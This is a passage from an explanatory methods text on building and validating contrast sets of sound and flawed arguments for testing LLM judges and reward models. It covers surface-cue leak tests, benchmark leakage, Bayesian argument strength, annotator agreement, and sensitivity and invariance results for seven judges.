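If a person writes the sound version and a language model writes the flawed one, a scorer can separate them by recognising the model's style. Chen and colleagues describe the general problem, in which the way a text was produced also determines its label. They audited a corpus with this problem, built by a team that overlapped with their own. The preferred texts fell within a narrow range of lengths, and a program that used only surface features picked them out in 99.6% of 5,078 pairs.

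A sensible precaution is to have one model rewrite each version separately, with the same instructions and settings and no indication of which one is flawed. Any stylistic features it adds should then appear in both.

A model that rewrites the arguments may repair the flaw or introduce small, unrelated differences between the two versions. Rewriting the shared sentences once, copying them into both versions, and rewriting only the differing sentence separately is safer. Someone must then check that the flaw is still there. The case for rewriting rests on reasoning about where cues come from, so builders should test whether it worked on their own set.

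### Testing for leaks

A leak test checks whether the matching succeeded. The builder trains a simple program to tell sound versions from flawed ones using only surface features. If the program does better than chance, those features reveal some of the answers, and a scorer could also be succeeding by using them.

Chen and colleagues use three programs, each of which sees more of the surface than the one before:

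| Program | What it uses | Likely problem if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | Number of words | Uneven lengths |
| Surface counts | Ten measures, including punctuation, line breaks, digits, capitals, hedges and words like "all" | Formatting, numbers or hedging |
| Character sequences | Strings of three to five characters | Recurring words and phrases |

All three are logistic regressions, a basic type of statistical classifier, and Chen and colleagues did not tune them. None of them takes the evidence for a claim as input, so none can test whether the evidence supports the claim. Success by the third program is harder to interpret than success by the others, because character sequences carry some of the content. In a set of arguments, those sequences might capture the flaw itself.

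The builder should test the programs on items they were not trained on. All versions of one base argument need to be in the same portion, either training or test, or a program can recognise the argument and recall its label. The builder should also retrain each program on shuffled labels. If a program still beats chance, the test contains a mistake.

The programs should also see the texts the way the scorer will. Suppose the arguments in a set range from 30 to 300 words and the flawed version is always three words longer. A program that sees one argument at a time can learn almost nothing from its length about whether it is flawed, but a program that sees both versions can find the flawed one every time by picking the longer.

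Small sets make a leak hard to rule out. With 100 pairs, a program that guesses at random can easily score from 40% to 60%. A builder needs nearly 800 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a program that is right 55% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level.

### What the public datasets leak

Chen and colleagues ran their programs on five public datasets for testing LLM judges and reward models. Four contain pairs of answers, and the programs chose the preferred answer in 55% to 67% of those pairs. The table gives the best result for each dataset, with Cohen's kappa (0 is chance) beside the percentages.

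| Dataset | Where the labels come from | Correct on pairs | Kappa, pairs | Kappa, single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% | 0.348 | 0.300 |
| RewardBench | Assigned when the pair was built | 62.4% | 0.249 | 0.303 |
| RewardBench 2 | Assigned when the pair was built | 62.4% | 0.248 | 0.200 |
| RM-Bench | Assigned when the pair was built | 54.7% | 0.095 | 0.221 |
| HelpSteer2 | Human ratings | No pairs | – | 0.068 |

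RM-Bench, which varies style on purpose, leaked the least on pairs. MT-Bench leaked the most, although its labels come from human votes on the answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that these votes may partly reflect a preference for longer answers, but they can't separate this from other explanations.

They also argue that the single-answer results look fine and that the leak appears only when the programs compare pairs. Much of this contrast comes from the units, because they compare kappas for single answers with percentages for pairs. When kappa is used for both, RewardBench and RM-Bench leak more on single answers than on pairs.

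RewardBench also shows how a length control can fail. According to Chen and colleagues, its builders tried to remove the advantage of long answers by keeping the preferred answer no longer than the rejected one. But in the released data, the preferred answer is longer in 40.3% of pairs. In the other 59.7% it is shorter or the same length, so a reward model that simply favours short answers would beat chance.

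When length, tone or wording gives the answer away, a good score means less. Chen and colleagues propose reporting validation power, which is human agreement with the labels minus the agreement reached by the best program that uses only surface features. If people reach a kappa of 0.80 and the program reaches 0.35, validation power is 0.45. If the program does as well as people, a scorer's agreement with the labels is not evidence that it can do the task.

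But a leak doesn't prove that a particular scorer uses it. Most of the datasets use different labels, so only two of the twenty pairings of a training dataset with a different test dataset were possible. Kappa was only 0.157 and 0.109 in those two, so much of what the programs had learned was specific to one dataset. A scorer trained on that dataset could learn the same patterns. An LLM judge that has never seen it is more likely to benefit from a cue that matches a preference it already has, such as one for short or neatly formatted answers.

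The 55% to 67% range is a warning for builders of contrast sets, but it can't be used to estimate how much their sets give the answer away, because none of the five datasets is a collection of sound and unsound arguments.

### When removing one cue adds another

JudgeSense tests whether LLM judges give the same verdict when someone rewords their instructions. For one of its tasks, Bellibatlu and colleagues took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, where people preferred the longer answer in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. To remove this cue, they needed equal numbers of pairs won by the longer answer and by the shorter one.

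In an early build, they dropped comparisons from the larger group based on how decisive the votes were. This balanced the lengths but left one group much harder than the other. Annotators had been unanimous on 16% of the comparisons in the harder group and 54% in the easier one. A judge that was unusually good at close calls would have done better on the harder group, and the difference would have looked like a length bias.

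Bellibatlu and colleagues fixed this by matching the groups on the number of votes and the margin of victory as well. Each group in the final set of 130 pairs has 49 unanimous comparisons. The rule "choose the longer answer" is right 50.8% of the time.

The builder of a contrast set should balance length within each type and severity of flaw, not just across the whole set. Suppose the builder deletes pairs until the flawed version is longer in exactly half of those left. It could easily still be true that most of the longer flawed versions have subtle flaws and most of the shorter ones have obvious flaws. A scorer that misses subtle flaws would then seem to favour long arguments.

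Another correction in JudgeSense went too far. In a task where judges chose the more relevant of two passages, JudgeSense tried to stop them from simply matching words with the query by using wrong passages that shared as many words with it as possible. The wrong passages then shared more words with the query than the right ones did, so lower overlap gave away the answer. A leak test should therefore count accuracy well below 50% as a leak too. After this was fixed, choosing the passage with more overlap was right in 54.0% of 252 cases (95% confidence interval 47.8% to 60.0%), which is consistent with no leak but also with a sizeable one.

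The answer can also leak from outside the texts. The first version of JudgeSense always put the correct candidate first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. In a later build, the choice of instructions followed the same alternating pattern as the correct answers, so a judge could predict the answer from the instructions alone. Bellibatlu and colleagues found this pattern by looking for rules that predicted the answer and by checking how well a judge with no understanding would score. They recommend reporting that score for every benchmark.

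### What matching cannot remove

Some flaws are changes in wording. If the flaw is a missing "may", putting the word back removes the flaw, and adding a hedge elsewhere changes a different claim. Other flaws inherently change the length. When Chen and colleagues deleted the conditions under which an effect had been observed, the sentence's length changed by a median of 13.0%, more than their 10% rule was meant to allow. Strengthening a quantifier changed it by only 3.2%.

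In these cases, builders can balance the cue across the set. For hedges, they can add control edits that delete a "may" where the evidence justifies the firmer claim. A scorer that lowers its mark whenever a hedge disappears will then wrongly mark down these edits.

Niven and Kao's mirroring also works for some arguments. In the flawed Mill Road version, injuries on the other roads fell by the same proportion. That evidence is a poor reason to lower the speed limit but a fair reason to conclude that the lower limit made little difference in the next town. Pairing each conclusion with each version of the evidence puts each version in one sound argument and one unsound one. Mirroring is impossible when the flaw is a bare assertion in place of evidence, because the assertion doesn't support the opposite conclusion either.

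A leak test also can't rule out cues that its programs don't measure. Niven and Kao noticed that BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did, apparently because it had learned when to ignore the word and use other cues. A stronger model may find patterns that programs based on word counts and character sequences miss.

Finally, a flaw can make an argument sound odd. In the vaccine example, the version with the broken inference contains the claim that polio struck 28 in every 100,000 vaccinated children and "spared the other 99,972". Few people would describe a trial this way, so a scorer might give this version a low mark for its strange phrasing rather than for the missing comparison with unvaccinated children. Rewording it may not help, because any natural account of the trial would include that comparison.

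The builder can instead write a sound version that is just as odd:

> Polio later spared 99,972 in every 100,000 of the vaccinated children and 99,929 in every 100,000 of the others.

This sentence has nineteen words, like the flawed one, and gives the same information as the original comparison of 28 with 71. If a scorer marks down both oddly phrased versions equally, it is probably reacting to the phrasing. If it marks down only the version without the comparison, the phrasing is unlikely to be the reason.

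## Confirming that the altered argument is really worse

Matching two versions for length, tone and phrasing is wasted effort if the edit didn't make the argument worse. A scorer that gave both the same mark would be right, but the tester would record a missed flaw. Some edits meant to weaken an argument don't. When Chen and colleagues had people check 288 edits intended to push a claim beyond its evidence, the majority confirmed only 246. On the unchecked set, a scorer that always agreed with the majority would have appeared to miss 15% of the flaws.

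### Fallacies with sound counterparts

Having the form of a named fallacy is not enough to make an argument unsound. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, showed that arguments from ignorance, circular arguments and slippery slopes each have the same structure as arguments that people widely accept. They concluded that the textbook examples are bad because of their content.

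An argument from ignorance treats the lack of evidence against a claim as a reason to believe it. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is the usual bad example. "This drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" has the same form, but it is a good argument if researchers have looked properly. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, describe a staff picnic whose organiser reports that Smith hasn't said he's not coming. If nobody has answered the invitation, it is too early to count on Smith, but if everybody has, he is coming. Changing "nobody" to "everybody" turns a bad argument into a good one of the same form.

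Appeals to authority vary in the same way. Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, points out that power need not have any systematic connection with truth, but an opinion based on relevant expertise can be strong evidence. Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, note that traditional approaches to evaluating arguments ignore how reliable the source is.

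A slippery slope argument opposes a step on the grounds that it will lead to something worse. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, give the example of arguing that a ban on private ownership of automatic weapons would be the first step towards a communist state, which is weak because the outcome is so improbable. But Corner and Hahn (2007), in *Evaluating the Meta-Slope*, report that several philosophers view slippery slopes more favourably, often citing historical cases of gradual change. Experiments by Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, suggest one way that a first step could really lead to the feared outcome. People are more likely to put the two in the same category when they are similar. An editor could therefore weaken a slippery slope argument by making the feared outcome less like the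 first step.

### Premises that readers supply

Everyday arguments leave premises out. Wachsmuth and colleagues quote an argument against censoring Mark Twain from a debate website: "In Huckleberry Finn, Twain captured the essence of everyday midwest American English." This supports the conclusion only if the reader adds a premise, such as that an accurate record of how people spoke should stay intact. Some readers will add it without noticing, and others will think a step is missing.

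*An Epistemic Principle of Charity in Informal Argument Evaluation* (Madsen, Oaksford and colleagues, 2024) discusses the principle that listeners should not take a speaker to be irrational without evidence. A charitable reader may repair the flaw an editor planted. In the vaccine example, the version with the broken inference leaves out the polio rate among unvaccinated children. A reader who remembers that rate can fill it in and reasonably find the argument sound.

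The flawed Mill Road argument includes the fact that injuries fell just as much on the other roads, which undermines its conclusion. This makes it harder for a charitable reader to repair than an argument that omits a supporting fact. A determined reader could still suppose that drivers who slowed down on five roads slowed down everywhere.

When the flaw is an omission, annotators need to be told what they may fill in. For example, they could be told to judge the argument on its stated premises and common knowledge. The scorer needs the same instruction, or it will be doing a different task.

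### Strength as a likelihood ratio

Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, offer a standard that doesn't depend on the argument's form. They treat an argument as evidence, e, for a claim, C. P(C) is how strongly the reader believes the claim beforehand, as a probability from 0 to 1. Bayes' rule gives how strongly the reader should believe it afterwards:

P(C | e) = P(e | C) P(C) ÷ [P(e | C) P(C) + P(e | ¬C) P(¬C)]

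Here ¬C means that the claim is false. How far the belief should move depends on the likelihood ratio:

P(e | C) ÷ P(e | ¬C)

The ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The evidence supports the claim if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and is irrelevant if the ratio is 1.

Suppose that a reader gives a drug a probability of 0.5 of being safe. Each study of the drug has a 0.3 chance of detecting a real side effect and never reports a false one, and the studies are independent. If the drug is safe, a study is certain to come out clean. If it isn't, the study still has a 0.7 chance of coming out clean. After one clean study, the probability that the drug is safe is

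0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.59

Ten studies would all miss a real side effect with a probability of only 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028. After ten clean studies, the probability is

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.028 × 0.5) = 0.97

The likelihood ratio is 1.4 for one study and 35 for ten, so changing "ten studies" to "one study" weakens the argument by a known amount. Changing it to "ten reports of one study" weakens the argument equally if the extra reports add no evidence. Annotators who notice only the word "ten" might miss this flaw, but the calculation reveals it.

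Hahn gives two reasons to accept this standard. People whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept sets of bets that are certain to lose. Formal results also show that following the rules minimises the inaccuracy of a person's beliefs, when inaccuracy is measured as the squared difference between belief and truth.

The account gives degrees of strength, while "sound" and "unsound" are two categories. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, describe the textbook cases as weak rather than unsound. Someone building a contrast set with these two labels has to decide how much support the conclusion needs, and 0.59 is surely too little to call a drug safe. They can avoid that decision by asking only which version is weaker.

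The likelihood ratio also takes the premises as given, so it can't reveal a false one. Nor does it measure how much an outcome matters, which affects the strength of an argument that recommends an action. Hahn and Oaksford compare the warning that legalising cannabis would increase heroin use with the warning that it would make people listen to more reggae. Even if both outcomes were equally likely, the first would be the stronger argument. In the Mill Road example, the ratio bears on whether a lower limit prevents injuries, but not on whether preventing them is worth slower journeys.

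### How people rated stronger and weaker versions

In Oaksford and Hahn's 2004 experiment, people found arguments that cited 50 studies more convincing than arguments that cited one. Hahn and colleagues wanted a less obvious difference, so they varied the source instead. Seventy-three students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues on four topics and rated, from 0 to 10, how convinced the listener should now be.

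| What differed | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the source (such as a research body or passers-by on television) | 5.58 | 3.21 |
| Type of evidence (positive or negative) | 4.53 | 4.27 |
| Listener's earlier belief ("fairly convinced" or "sort of believed") | 4.47 | 4.32 |

All three differences were statistically significant and in the direction the Bayesian account predicts, but only the first is large. A builder could hardly count on a few annotators to notice a difference of 0.15 points in a single pair.

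A second experiment, with 72 undergraduates, included arguments of the same form as the one about ghosts. One argument was that a book was on the library shelf, since the catalogue didn't show otherwise. Its average rating was 6.16, compared with 3.36 for arguments of this form across all four topics. The raters evidently did not reject arguments just for having this form.

Hahn and Oaksford's 2007 paper extended the experiments to circular arguments and slippery slopes, and concluded that Bayesian accounts of reasoning can also apply to argumentation. A later review, *Rational argument, rational inference*, describes a stricter test by Harris, Hsu and Madsen. Participants rated arguments that a policy was bad because Hitler had adopted it, then estimated what proportions of good and bad policies Hitler had been responsible for. Bayes' rule, applied to those estimates, predicted 92% of the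 variation in ratings between topics, but there were only five topics, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds.

Madsen and colleagues found more mixed results. They wrote strong and weak versions of six arguments, each with the form of a named fallacy, and gave half of their 232 participants the strong versions and half the weak ones. Ratings differed significantly for only two arguments, the argument from silence and the nirvana fallacy (rejecting a solution because it is imperfect). The difference was borderline for the argument from ignorance and not significant for the slippery slope, the personal attack and the comparison with Hitler.

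Madsen and colleagues call their changes in argument strength "tentative at best". Their participants also never saw both versions of an argument, whereas the Cardiff participants in the first experiment rated every version. Either could explain the weaker results. It makes sense to show annotators both versions, because their task is to compare them.

### The objection that nobody knows the probabilities

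Hahn and Oaksford discuss a common objection, which they find in work by Walton and by Ennis, that most arguments don't come with exact probabilities and inventing them is artificial. They reply that the figures can be as rough as the problem allows. Someone might use only five values, from 0.1 for "very unlikely" to 0.9 for "almost certain", and then check whether the answer changes when the values do.

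A contrast set needs even less than this, because the label depends only on which version is weaker. In the drug example, the detection rate of 0.3 was a guess. Other guesses give different probabilities that the drug is safe, but the same order:

| Chance that a study detects a real side effect | After one clean study | After ten clean studies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
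| 0.5 | 0.67 | Over 0.99 |

Readers with different starting beliefs will also agree on the order, as long as they agree about how good the studies are.

The objection is stronger when an edit improves an argument in one way and worsens it in another. Suppose one version cites a single excellent study that found no side effect and had a 0.9 chance of detecting a real one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. The other cites ten poorer studies that also found none. Their combined ratio is 35 if each has a detection rate of 0.3, but 9 if the rate is 0.2. Nobody can label such a pair without knowing the rates, so the builder should state them in the text or leave the pair out.

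### Asking annotators which version is worse

Annotators can show whether readers understand an edit as the writer meant it, which a calculation can't. But Hahn warns that testing arguments on a group of people establishes only that the group found some of them strong, not that the group was right. A label is safest when the builder can explain why one version is worse and annotators who haven't heard the explanation agree.

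Chen and colleagues had three annotators label 478 pairs of sentences independently. The annotators did not know which sentence was edited, what kind of edit it was, or any model's output about it. They judged only whether the second sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed.

Annotators should see the two versions of an argument in random order and say which is worse, or that there is no difference. The third option makes them less likely to confirm the alteration by chance. If three annotators guess between two versions, a majority will pick the altered one half the time. If "no difference" is an equally likely third answer, this falls to 26%.

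Annotators should also explain their choice, because they may pick the right version for the wrong reason. If an annotator marks down the vaccine argument with the broken inference because "spared the other 99,972" sounds odd, they have not confirmed that the comparison is missing.

Builders should then report how often annotators agreed, both as a raw figure and corrected for chance. In Chen and colleagues' data, two annotators gave the same answer to a pair 85.2% of the time on average. Fleiss' kappa, a correction for three or more raters, is

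κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

and came to 0.776, which implies a chance agreement of about 0.34.

High agreement doesn't mean that the edits worked. One type of edit restated a single observation as a general claim. Annotators agreed about these edits 85.2% of the time, but confirmed only 26 of 45. In many of the others, they agreed that the edited claim was no broader than the original.

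Low agreement can reveal a gap in the instructions. Some control edits added a phrase that described something more precisely. In one batch of 46, one annotator thought 32 changed how much the sentence claimed, while the other two almost never thought so. The instructions didn't cover this question, and Chen and colleagues excluded this type of edit because agreement was below their minimum of 0.75.

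### Dropping disputed pairs makes the test easier

Annotators probably disagree most about subtle flaws, so removing disputed pairs raises the share of obvious flaws. The scorer imagined earlier, which catches 95% of obvious flaws and 25% of subtle ones, would catch 67% of a set with 60 obvious flaws and 40 subtle ones. If annotators dispute half of the subtle pairs and the builder drops them, the same scorer would catch 78% of what is left. The real increase could be larger, because the subtle flaws that remain are likely to be the ones that are easier to catch.

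Dropping pairs also removes real flaws that people tend to overlook, such as treating ten reports of one study as ten separate pieces of evidence. A set without such flaws can't show that a scorer is better than the annotators.

Alternatively, a builder can keep the disputed pairs as a separate subset and grade each pair by the share of annotators who thought the flawed version was worse. A scorer's low score on this subset is ambiguous, because the scorer may have missed the flaw or the label may be wrong. The builder can reduce this ambiguity by keeping only disputed pairs for which a calculation or an expert's explanation supports the label.

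Comparisons between types of flaw can be misleading if annotators confirm some types more often than others. Chen and colleagues' annotators confirmed 81% of the edits that widened a claim and 90% of those that made it firmer. Filtering therefore removed a larger share of the widening edits, which might help explain why LLM judges noticed the remaining ones more readily. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the difference in detection was larger among pairs on which all three annotators agreed. Reporting how many edits of each type were kept lets readers consider whether filtering affected the comparison.

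### When a model certifies its own flaws

Human labelling is slow, so builders may have the model that wrote a flaw also confirm it. If they then test the same model as a scorer, the test is circular. Suppose a model plants 100 real flaws but recognises only 60 when it checks its work. The builders discard the other 40 as failed edits. If the model is consistent, it will then catch all 60 remaining flaws and score 100% instead of 60%. In practice the inflation may be smaller, since a model checking for a specific flaw may confirm some that it would miss when scoring.

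If the model makes the opposite error and confirms a harmless edit as a flaw, it will probably agree with that label when it is tested later, while a better scorer will lose a point for correctly judging the edit harmless.

Chen and colleagues' remedy has four steps:

1. A model from one family writes the edit.
2. A model from a second family checks that the edit changed only what it was supposed to.
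3. Human annotators decide whether the edit changed the correct verdict.
4. Models from a third family act as judges.

Using separate model families prevents a model from evaluating its own output, but models from different developers may still make the same errors. The human decision in the third step keeps these shared errors out of the labels.

A compromise that takes less human work is to have a model check every argument and people check a sample, as LoFa did. Even if the model was wrong in only 5% of cases, nearly a thousand of LoFa's 19,492 arguments would have the wrong label. Such errors matter most if they cluster in one type of flaw, so the sample should include enough arguments with each type.

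### Logic solvers and fact checks

A logic solver is a program that determines whether a conclusion follows from premises written in formal notation, so the result doesn't depend on annotators agreeing. Given "all swans are white" and "this bird is white", it can prove that "this bird is a swan" doesn't follow, because the bird might be some other white bird.

But the solver shows only that an argument is deductively invalid, which is the wrong standard for most everyday arguments. Suppose that half of the birds on a lake are swans, that all of the swans are white and that a tenth of the other birds are white. A white bird then has a 91% chance of being a swan, so its colour is good evidence that it is one, even though the inference is invalid. Conversely, "God exists, because God exists" is valid, but it gives nobody a reason to change their mind.

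Someone also has to translate the argument into formal notation and decide which unstated premises to include. If a language model does this, its mistakes can end up in the labels despite the solver's proof.

A fact check can confirm that a premise is false. For example, the published results of the polio trial are enough to show that 71 is the right figure and 171 is wrong. But they don't show whether a false figure weakens the case for the conclusion, or whether true figures support it. A fact check can also help confirm that a claim is exaggerated when the source states the limits of its findings, such as the ages of the people tested.

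| Source of the label | Flaws it can certify | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Logic solver | Invalid steps in deductive arguments | Whether evidence is strong or weak, and whether premises are true |
| Fact check | False figures, names and events | Whether true premises support the conclusion |
| Bayesian calculation | Weaker evidence, when the order holds for any plausible probabilities | Whether premises are true, and how readers understand the text |
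| Blind annotators | Flaws of any type that readers can recognise | Flaws that most readers overlook |

The three flawed vaccine arguments need different combinations of these checks. The one with the false figure needs a fact check. For the one with the missing comparison, a builder can reason that a low polio rate among vaccinated children would be expected if the disease is rare anyway, and then ask annotators whether they notice that the comparison is missing. For the one that replaces the results with an assertion, the label depends mainly on the annotators' judgment.

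## Measuring whether a scorer responds to the flaw

After settling the labels, a tester can run a scorer on the set. Turning the scores into a measure of how well the scorer detects flaws takes several steps.

### From scores to verdicts

In this invented example, a scorer rated five base arguments, a flawed version of each, and a control edit of each on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Argument | Base | Flawed | Control | Drop after flaw | Drop after control |
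|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

The simplest summary is the mean score drop, which is 1.0 point for the flawed versions and 0.2 for the control edits.

One point means more on a five-point scale than on a hundred-point scale. To compare scorers that use different scales, the tester divides the mean drop by a standard deviation, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. Dividing by the standard deviation of the five drops (1.58) gives 0.63, which reflects how consistent the drops are. Dividing by the standard deviation of the base scores (1.14) gives 0.88, which compares the drop with the ordinary differences in score between arguments. Either is reasonable, but the tester has to state which standard deviation they used.

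An average can hide differences between arguments. Argument 1 lost more points than the other four combined, and the flawed version of argument 4 scored one point higher than the base. So the tester also turns each pair of scores into a verdict of "base better", "altered better" or "tie". The correct verdict is "base better" for a flawed version and "tie" for a control edit.

Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, proposed a measure that gives credit for both kinds of right answer. They designed it for programs that score machine translations, but it works for any scorer:

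pairwise accuracy = (pairs in the right order + pairs rightly tied) ÷ all pairs

The invented scorer put three of the five flawed pairs in the right order and rightly tied four of the five control pairs, so its pairwise accuracy is 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7.

Many older ranking statistics give no credit for ties. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate this with six translations, four of them equally good. One program ties those four correctly but puts the other two in the wrong order. A second never contradicts the human order but gives all six translations different scores, so it misses every tie. Three of the older statistics give the second program a perfect score, but its pairwise accuracy is 0.60, compared with 0.93 for the first.

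Some scorers almost never produce a tie. In the translation data, a scorer based on GPT-4 tied between 47% and 70% of pairs, depending on the languages, while two trained models that output decimals tied at most 1.3%. Reward models also output decimals, so nearly every control edit would change their scores slightly. The usual solution, which *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024) describes, is to treat any difference smaller than a threshold ε as a tie. The tester should choose ε on separate items, because a value tuned to the test set will make the scorer look better than it is.

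If ε is 2 in the example, only two flawed versions count as worse, but all five control edits count as ties. Pairwise accuracy is still 0.7, although the scorer now misses one more flaw and raises one fewer false alarm. Reporting separate accuracies for the flawed versions and the control edits would show this change.

### Sensitivity and invariance

Chen and colleagues define the two numbers as follows:

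R = flaw edits that change the verdict ÷ all flaw edits

S = control edits that leave the verdict unchanged ÷ all control edits

If any difference in score counts as a change, the invented scorer's sensitivity (R) and invariance (S) are both 4 ÷ 5.

But R includes argument 4, whose score went up. The published definition counts any change of verdict, so a scorer gets credit for preferring the flawed version. This could easily happen with the vaccine argument, where the false figure of 171 makes the case for the vaccine look stronger. A directional form avoids the problem:

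directional R = flaw edits that lower the score ÷ all flaw edits

This is 0.6 for the invented scorer. The tester should report the remaining 0.2 separately, because rewarding a flaw is a worse error than overlooking it.

A fixed pass mark can hide a scorer's reaction to a flaw. If a tester called every argument with a score of 6 or more "sound", argument 5 would keep that verdict even though its score fell from 8 to 6. The same pass mark is also stricter with some scorers than with others. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve LLM judges scored Brazilian exam essays from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average, although all twelve correlated about equally well with human scores. Comparing each altered version's score with that of its own base argument largely avoids this problem.

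### Why neither number is enough alone

Suppose that two scorers each rate 100 flawed versions and 100 control edits, and that a reaction means a drop in score.

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions to 100 flawed versions | 32 | 70 |
| Reactions to 100 control edits | 5 | 60 |
| Sensitivity, R | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Invariance, S | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Flaw reactions minus control reactions | 0.27 | 0.10 |

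B's R is more than twice A's, but B also marks down 60 of the 100 harmless rewordings, so it probably marked down many of the flawed versions merely because their wording had changed. When B lowers a score, there is a 54% chance (70 in 130) that the edit introduced a flaw, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. For A, the chance is 86% (32 in 37), so a lower score from A is much stronger evidence of a flaw, though A is still a poor detector because it misses 68 flaws.

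S alone is also a poor guide. A scorer that gives every argument a 7 has a perfect S of 1 but an R of 0, and a scorer that changes its verdict after every edit has an R of 1 but an S of 0.

The difference in the last row of the table is 0 for both of these extremes, and also for a scorer that reacts at random, so Chen and colleagues go too far when they argue from the extremes that no single number can distinguish a valid judge from a broken one. But the difference doesn't show how a scorer fails. A scorer that reacted to 77 flaws and 50 control edits would match A's 0.27, yet it would be of little use to a writing tutor because it would mark down half of all harmless rewordings. It is therefore best to report R and S together.

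### Comparing scorers at the same invariance

B might do better if small drops didn't count. The next table continues the invented example but counts only B's larger drops.

| Smallest drop that counts | Flaws | Control edits | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 70 | 60 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 2 points | 44 | 25 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 3 points | 21 | 5 | 0.21 | 0.95 |

With its threshold at three points, B has the same invariance as A but catches only 21 flaws to A's 32. A is the better scorer for anyone who can tolerate false alarms on 5% of harmless edits. If B had still caught 45 flaws at three points, it would have been the better scorer, and its original threshold would have been too low. The first comparison couldn't distinguish between these two cases.

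Plotting R against S for every threshold gives a curve for each scorer. If one scorer's curve is higher throughout, that scorer is better however many false alarms the user accepts. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

A scorer that only answers "sound" or "unsound" gives a single point, not a curve. Chen and colleagues instead ask LLM judges for a grade and apply the threshold themselves. This works even when the developer reveals nothing about how the model reaches its answer.

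### Seven LLM judges and overstated scientific claims

Chen and colleagues made this comparison for seven LLM judges, which graded whether a scientific sentence claimed more than its evidence supported. The test used the 246 overclaiming edits that human annotators had confirmed, of which 116 widened a claim (scope) and 130 made it firmer (strength). A further 96 edits served as controls and changed only the formatting, register or clause order. Every type of edit met the preset minimum of 75% agreement between annotators.

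For each judge, the researchers picked a threshold that kept S at 0.90 or above. The last column shows how often each judge repeated its grade when given the same sentence again.

| Judge | S | R | R, scope | R, strength | Same grade again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 | 0.41 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 | 1.00 |
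| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 | 0.68 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 | – |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the control edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim go beyond its evidence. Even the most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of them.

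Most of Haiku's 56.1% reaction rate must be a response to the overclaiming. Random variation could explain some of it, since Haiku gave the same grade when rerun only 41% of the time. But random variation should affect the control edits too, and only 8.3% of those changed its verdict.

The averages are more trustworthy than the ranking, because the judges' S values are not exactly matched and range from 0.906 to 0.979. With 96 control edits, one changed verdict moves S by about 0.01. GLM's grades were so concentrated on a few values that only two thresholds were usable. With a wider spread of grades, another threshold might have given it a higher R at a somewhat lower S.

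All seven judges reacted more often to wider claims than to firmer ones, with an average gap of 0.121. Resampling the original sentences gave a 95% interval of 0.052 to 0.189. On the pairs where all three annotators agreed, the gap was 0.125.

This is good evidence that a gap exists for this group of judges, but not that it is large. Before the experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted a gap of 0.33 and said that anything below 0.10 would refute their hypothesis. The result was above 0.10, but the interval extends well below it. For Llama 4 Scout, the gap was only 0.003.

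Results for individual types of scope and strength edit also overlap. The judges reacted to 44.5% of strengthened quantifiers (such as "some" to "all") and to the same share of claims extended to a neighbouring field, but to only 21.0% of deleted hedges. They reacted to 37.9% of the strength edits that deleted the conditions under which an effect had been observed, a higher rate than for two of the four kinds of scope edit. A different grouping, chosen after seeing the results, explained 50% of the variation between edit types, compared with 40% for scope and strength.

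Length could also affect the gap, because scope edits usually lengthened a sentence and strength edits usually shortened it. Chen and colleagues found that the judges graded longer sentences slightly higher, and argued that this would hide some of the gap, making 0.121 a minimum. That doesn't necessarily follow, because their R counts changes in either direction. A judge that graded a sentence higher for being longer would also count as having responded to the edit. The gap was larger among edits that lengthened the sentence (0.149) than among those that shortened it (0.073).

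The study has other limits. It tested single sentences against evidence, not whole arguments, so it can't show whether a judge would notice an irrelevant premise or a missing comparison. The researchers used four domains but did not report results for each. All seven judges are small or low-cost models, and stronger ones may do better. One claim in the abstract, that asking a model to be accurate has opposite effects on the two kinds of overclaiming, depends on an experiment that the paper lists as not yet done.

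### Scoring alone or side by side

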